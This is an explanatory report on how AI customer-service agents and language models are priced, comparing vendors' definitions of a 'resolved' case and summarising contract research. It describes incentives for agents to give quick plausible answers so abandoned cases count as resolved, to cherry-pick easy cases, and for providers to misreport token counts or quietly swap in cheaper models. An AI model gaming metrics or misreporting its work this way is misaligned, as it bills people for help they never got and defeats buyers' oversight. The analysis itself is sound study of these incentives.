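When a vendor charges per action, the buyer pays more for tasks that take more work. In Salesforce's examples, an agent takes two actions to answer "Where is my order?", which costs $0.20, and five to help a technician schedule an appointment, which costs $0.50. One of those five is a second search for free appointment times, so the buyer pays again when the agent repeats a step.

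The order question costs ten times as much at $2 a conversation. Martin writes in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* that this price drew criticism. Salesforce (2025) then added the price per action, and in 2026 introduced the price per resolution for Help Agent, a ready-made product. A price per resolution has the same weakness as a flat fee per paratransit trip, because a one-step case earns the vendor as much as a fifteen-step case.

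Fin's price is blended, but the fixed fee hardly matters to a large buyer. A shop with 2,000 resolved cases a month pays $1,979.50, of which the fixed fee is 2.5%. The vendor earns more for each additional case it resolves, unless the buyer has fewer than 50. For telephone calls, Intercom combines a monthly charge for the number, a charge per minute and a charge per outcome, so it also earns something from calls that its agent doesn't resolve.

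The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) adds that Salesforce negotiates contracts tied to a buyer's extra sales or lower costs. Such contracts can suffer from deadweight, which means paying for results that would have happened anyway, as payment by results does in employment services. The payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales could come from a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that the two sides may argue over who caused it.

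### When a case counts as resolved

A buyer who pays for resolved cases needs a definition of "resolved", which the vendor normally writes. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions. The table compares three vendors' rules in mid-2026. Intercom's rules come from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, and Salesforce's come from Martin's interview with an executive, Prasad Raje. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, introduced its rules on 18 May.

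| | Intercom | Salesforce | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer goes silent after an answer | Resolved | Resolved after two hours of messaging or ten minutes on the telephone, if there were at least two turns of messages | Resolved after 72 hours, if Zendesk's language model judges that the answer satisfied the request |
| Customer comes back | No charge if she returns to the same conversation | Only what happens within the session counts | No charge if she follows up within 72 hours |
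| Agent passes the case to staff | Usually free | Free, unless the customer's last feedback is positive | Free |

A customer who stops replying may have got her answer or given up. Martin asked Raje whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a successful resolution. He replied that Salesforce can't see why customers leave or what they do next. Intercom charges for a customer who leaves in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes her to a person. The company doesn't charge if she leaves without answering Fin's clarifying question, because Fin hasn't yet given an answer.

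Intercom refunds the charge for a reopened case even if the customer returns after the bill has gone out, but only if they return to the same conversation. A customer who phones instead may not trigger the refund. Shortly before the May change, Zendesk treated one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. A single unsolved problem could therefore have produced two charges if both conversations passed the check.

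Zendesk (2026) says that a dedicated AI model independently confirms every resolution it charges for, which is a stricter check than a timer. But the model belongs to Zendesk and reads only the text of the conversation, so a conversation in which the agent promises a refund that never arrives may look satisfactory. Info-Tech Research Group's *Zendesk bets on AI that solves not just deflects* argues that nobody can verify Zendesk's claim without something like Quality Score, another Zendesk product, which grades every conversation.

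A vendor may also report a different resolution rate from the one it bills. Zendesk calls a case *verified* if it passes the model's check and *contained* if the customer went silent but the case failed the check. It bills only for verified cases, but since May 2026 the rate on its dashboard has included both. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told buyers that they might see an increase. If 1,000 conversations include 100 that are small talk, 300 that go to staff, 200 that are contained and 400 that are verified, the old formula gives a rate of 40% and the new one 60%, even though the service is the same.

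Buyers therefore can't compare vendors by their advertised rates. Salesforce and Zendesk, for example, measure different things. Salesforce says Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, while *Zendesk launches outcome AI platform with new pricing* (Mitchell, 2026) relays Zendesk's claim that its new platform can automate up to 84% of requests.

### Paying for the handover

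Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person or when Fin follows one of the buyer's general rules for passing cases to staff. It charges $0.99 when Fin completes a *Procedure*, a set of instructions written by the buyer, that ends in a handover. A shop that wants staff to deal with every refund above $500 might put that instruction in either place, so it needs to know that using a Procedure adds $0.99 a case to the cost of the staff's time. The charge may be fair if Fin has first collected the order details and checked the customer's identity.

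Sher also describes an exception that is hard to reconcile with Intercom's promise not to charge when a customer asks for a person. If the buyer has set Fin to collect information before the handover, and the customer stops replying without supplying it, Intercom marks the case as resolved and charges for it, even though the customer never got help from a person.

The gap between prices is larger in sales work. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin accepts a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it rejects one. In a doubtful case, Intercom earns $9 more if Fin accepts the prospect, while the buyer's sales staff spend time on someone who may never buy. The buyer sets the criteria, and precise ones ("at least 50 employees") leave far fewer doubtful cases than vague ones ("seriously interested").

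### A better resolution rate and a higher bill

Payment per resolved case gives a vendor two ways to avoid hard work. Suppose it earns $1 for each resolved case, and a proper attempt at a hard case costs it $0.50 in computing and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average loss of $0.20. Handing the case to staff immediately earns nothing and costs almost nothing. Giving a quick, plausible answer might cost $0.10, and if half the customers then go away and their cases count as resolved, it earns $0.40 on average. The vendor does best with the quick answer, although the customer would be better off with either of the others.

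The next example shows the buyer's costs. A shop has 700 easy cases and 300 hard ones a month. An easy case costs $4 for staff to handle, and a hard one costs $12. A careful agent resolves 600 easy cases and hands the other 400 cases, including all the hard ones, to staff. A persistent agent does equally well on the easy cases but tries to resolve the hard ones itself. It hands over 100 of the hard cases, and in the other 200 the customer stops replying. Of those 200 customers, 150 phone the shop. Each call costs $18 because the customer is annoyed and has to explain everything again. The other 50 give up.

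| | Staff only | Careful agent | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's resolution rate | – | 60% | 80% |
| Vendor's fee | $0 | $600 | $800 |
| Cost of staff | $6,400 | $4,000 | $4,300 |
| Total cost | $6,400 | $4,600 | $5,100 |
| Cost per case solved | $6.40 | $4.60 | $5.37 |
| Customers who give up | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The persistent agent has the better resolution rate, and its vendor earns $200 more, but the shop pays $500 more and loses some customers. Refunding the fee for the 150 customers who phoned would save the shop only $150. The shop can find the problem by matching phone calls to earlier chats, or by logging every request in its own system, as a transit agency should.

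The average cost of a case that reaches the staff also rises, from $6.40 with no agent to $10 with the careful agent. This increase is harmless because the staff now get mostly hard cases, as the vans in Pinellas County do.

### Paying by the token

Companies that sell direct access to language models commonly charge by the *token*, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Hard questions tend to need more tokens, so a provider has little reason to avoid them. But the provider also earns more from longer answers. If the price were $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 200 tokens would cost the buyer $2,000, and padding them to 600 tokens would raise the bill to $6,000. The buyer also pays as much for a failed attempt as for a successful one of the same length.

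The provider also reports how many tokens it used, and the same text can often be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might write "paratransit" as two tokens, "para" and "transit", while the provider bills for four shorter ones, and the buyer would see the same word either way.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) uses a principal-agent model to show that payment per token rewards this kind of misreporting. If providers had to disclose how the model generated the text, an implausible division of the text into tokens would arouse suspicion, and finding the most profitable false report would be provably hard. However, the paper presents an efficient algorithm that can still find false reports that overcharge users significantly without raising suspicion.

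The paper's remedy is to pay by the character. "Paratransit" has 11 characters however the provider divides it into tokens, and the buyer can count them. The provider then gains nothing by reporting false token counts, but it can still earn more by padding the output.

Paying per character could also create a new kind of hard job: answering in languages that average fewer characters per token. Suppose English averages four characters per token and another language averages two, and generating a million tokens costs the provider $6 in either language. At $2.50 per million characters, the provider earns $10 per million tokens of English but only $5 per million tokens of the other language, so it loses money on every answer in that language. The buyer could prevent this by setting a separate price per character for each language, but the contract would be longer.

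### Cheaper models and payment for quality

A provider can also promise its best model and quietly use a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) proposes paying according to an automated evaluation of the text. In an invented example, the best model costs the provider 2 cents an answer and passes the evaluation 80% of the time, and the cheap one costs 0.2 cents and passes 40% of the time. If the buyer pays 3 cents for every answer, the provider makes 1 cent with the best model and 2.8 cents with the cheap one.

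If the buyer pays only for answers that pass, the price has to be at least 4.5 cents to make the best model as profitable as the cheap one. The buyer then pays 3.6 cents an answer on average. It could lower this to about 2 cents by paying for answers in batches, for example 23 cents for a batch of ten if at least seven pass and nothing otherwise. The best model reaches seven about 88% of the time and the cheap one about 5% of the time, so the provider roughly breaks even with the best model and loses money with the cheap one. However, a provider that can switch models within a batch would gain slightly by using the cheap one for a single answer, so the buyer would have to pay a little more to prevent that.

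The batch rule works like a statistical test of which model produced the text, and the 2024 paper proves a general link between the best contracts and such tests. Its main contribution is contracts for buyers who don't know what each model costs the provider. The researchers derived contracts for several language-model benchmarks, and those that didn't rely on knowing these costs did only marginally worse than those that did.

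Paying for quality can bring cherry-picking back. At 4.5 cents for each pass, a question that even the best model answers acceptably only 30% of the time earns the provider an average of 1.35 cents but costs it 2 cents. To prevent cherry-picking, the buyer would have to pay more for hard questions or stop the provider from declining them. Training an agent to abstain when it is unsure makes declining easier, and the provider may have both good and bad reasons to do so.

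### Whether competition is enough

A vendor that annoys its buyers' customers may lose the contract. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* criticizes vendors' control over the definition of an outcome but concludes that buyers have the upper hand because they can refuse to renew. Salesforce changed its terms after complaints about the price per conversation. In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for some automatic replies that it had counted as resolutions if nobody responded within 72 hours. Zendesk also claims in its advertising that some rivals charge for conversations that simply end.

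Some vendors also accept losses to build a reputation. According to *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. A company concerned only with its margin on the next case would have resolved as few cases as possible. Intercom's chief executive says the company lost money on each resolution at first and later made healthy profits.

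Competition corrects vendors' faults best when buyers can see them. A buyer notices a price rise at once but may never learn why a customer went silent. It may also have paid in advance for a full contract term and written dozens of procedures for one vendor's agent, which makes switching harder. However, the buyer can read transcripts of the agent's work, while a transit agency can't review a van ride this way. Intercom lets buyers find every conversation they paid for, so a shop could phone a sample of the customers who went silent.

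Buyers often want an agent to hand hard cases over to a person. A widow closing her husband's account should probably talk to a person, and in the shop example the careful agent, which handed over every hard case, was the cheapest. As with taxis in paratransit, this is specialisation if the vendor's price reflects the easier work. It becomes a problem if the buyer cut its staff because it expected the agent to handle the hard cases too.

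No independent study appears to have measured whether AI vendors cherry-pick. The research on tokens and cheaper models shows what a provider could gain by doing so, but not that any provider does. The closest evidence is complaints from buyers. In a May 2024 reply to Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one forum user objected to paying $1.50 for conversations that customers had left, and said these made up about 60% of the "automated resolutions" in their own data. This figure comes from one anonymous buyer, and Zendesk has since changed its rules. Many of the customers who left without replying may also have been satisfied.

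A large buyer could test for cherry-picking by paying the same vendor per conversation for a random half of its cases and per resolution for the rest. It could then compare how often the agent hands over hard cases in each half and how many customers come back within a month. The vendor would have to be free to adjust the agent separately for each half, because an agent with the same settings would behave the same way under both payment methods.
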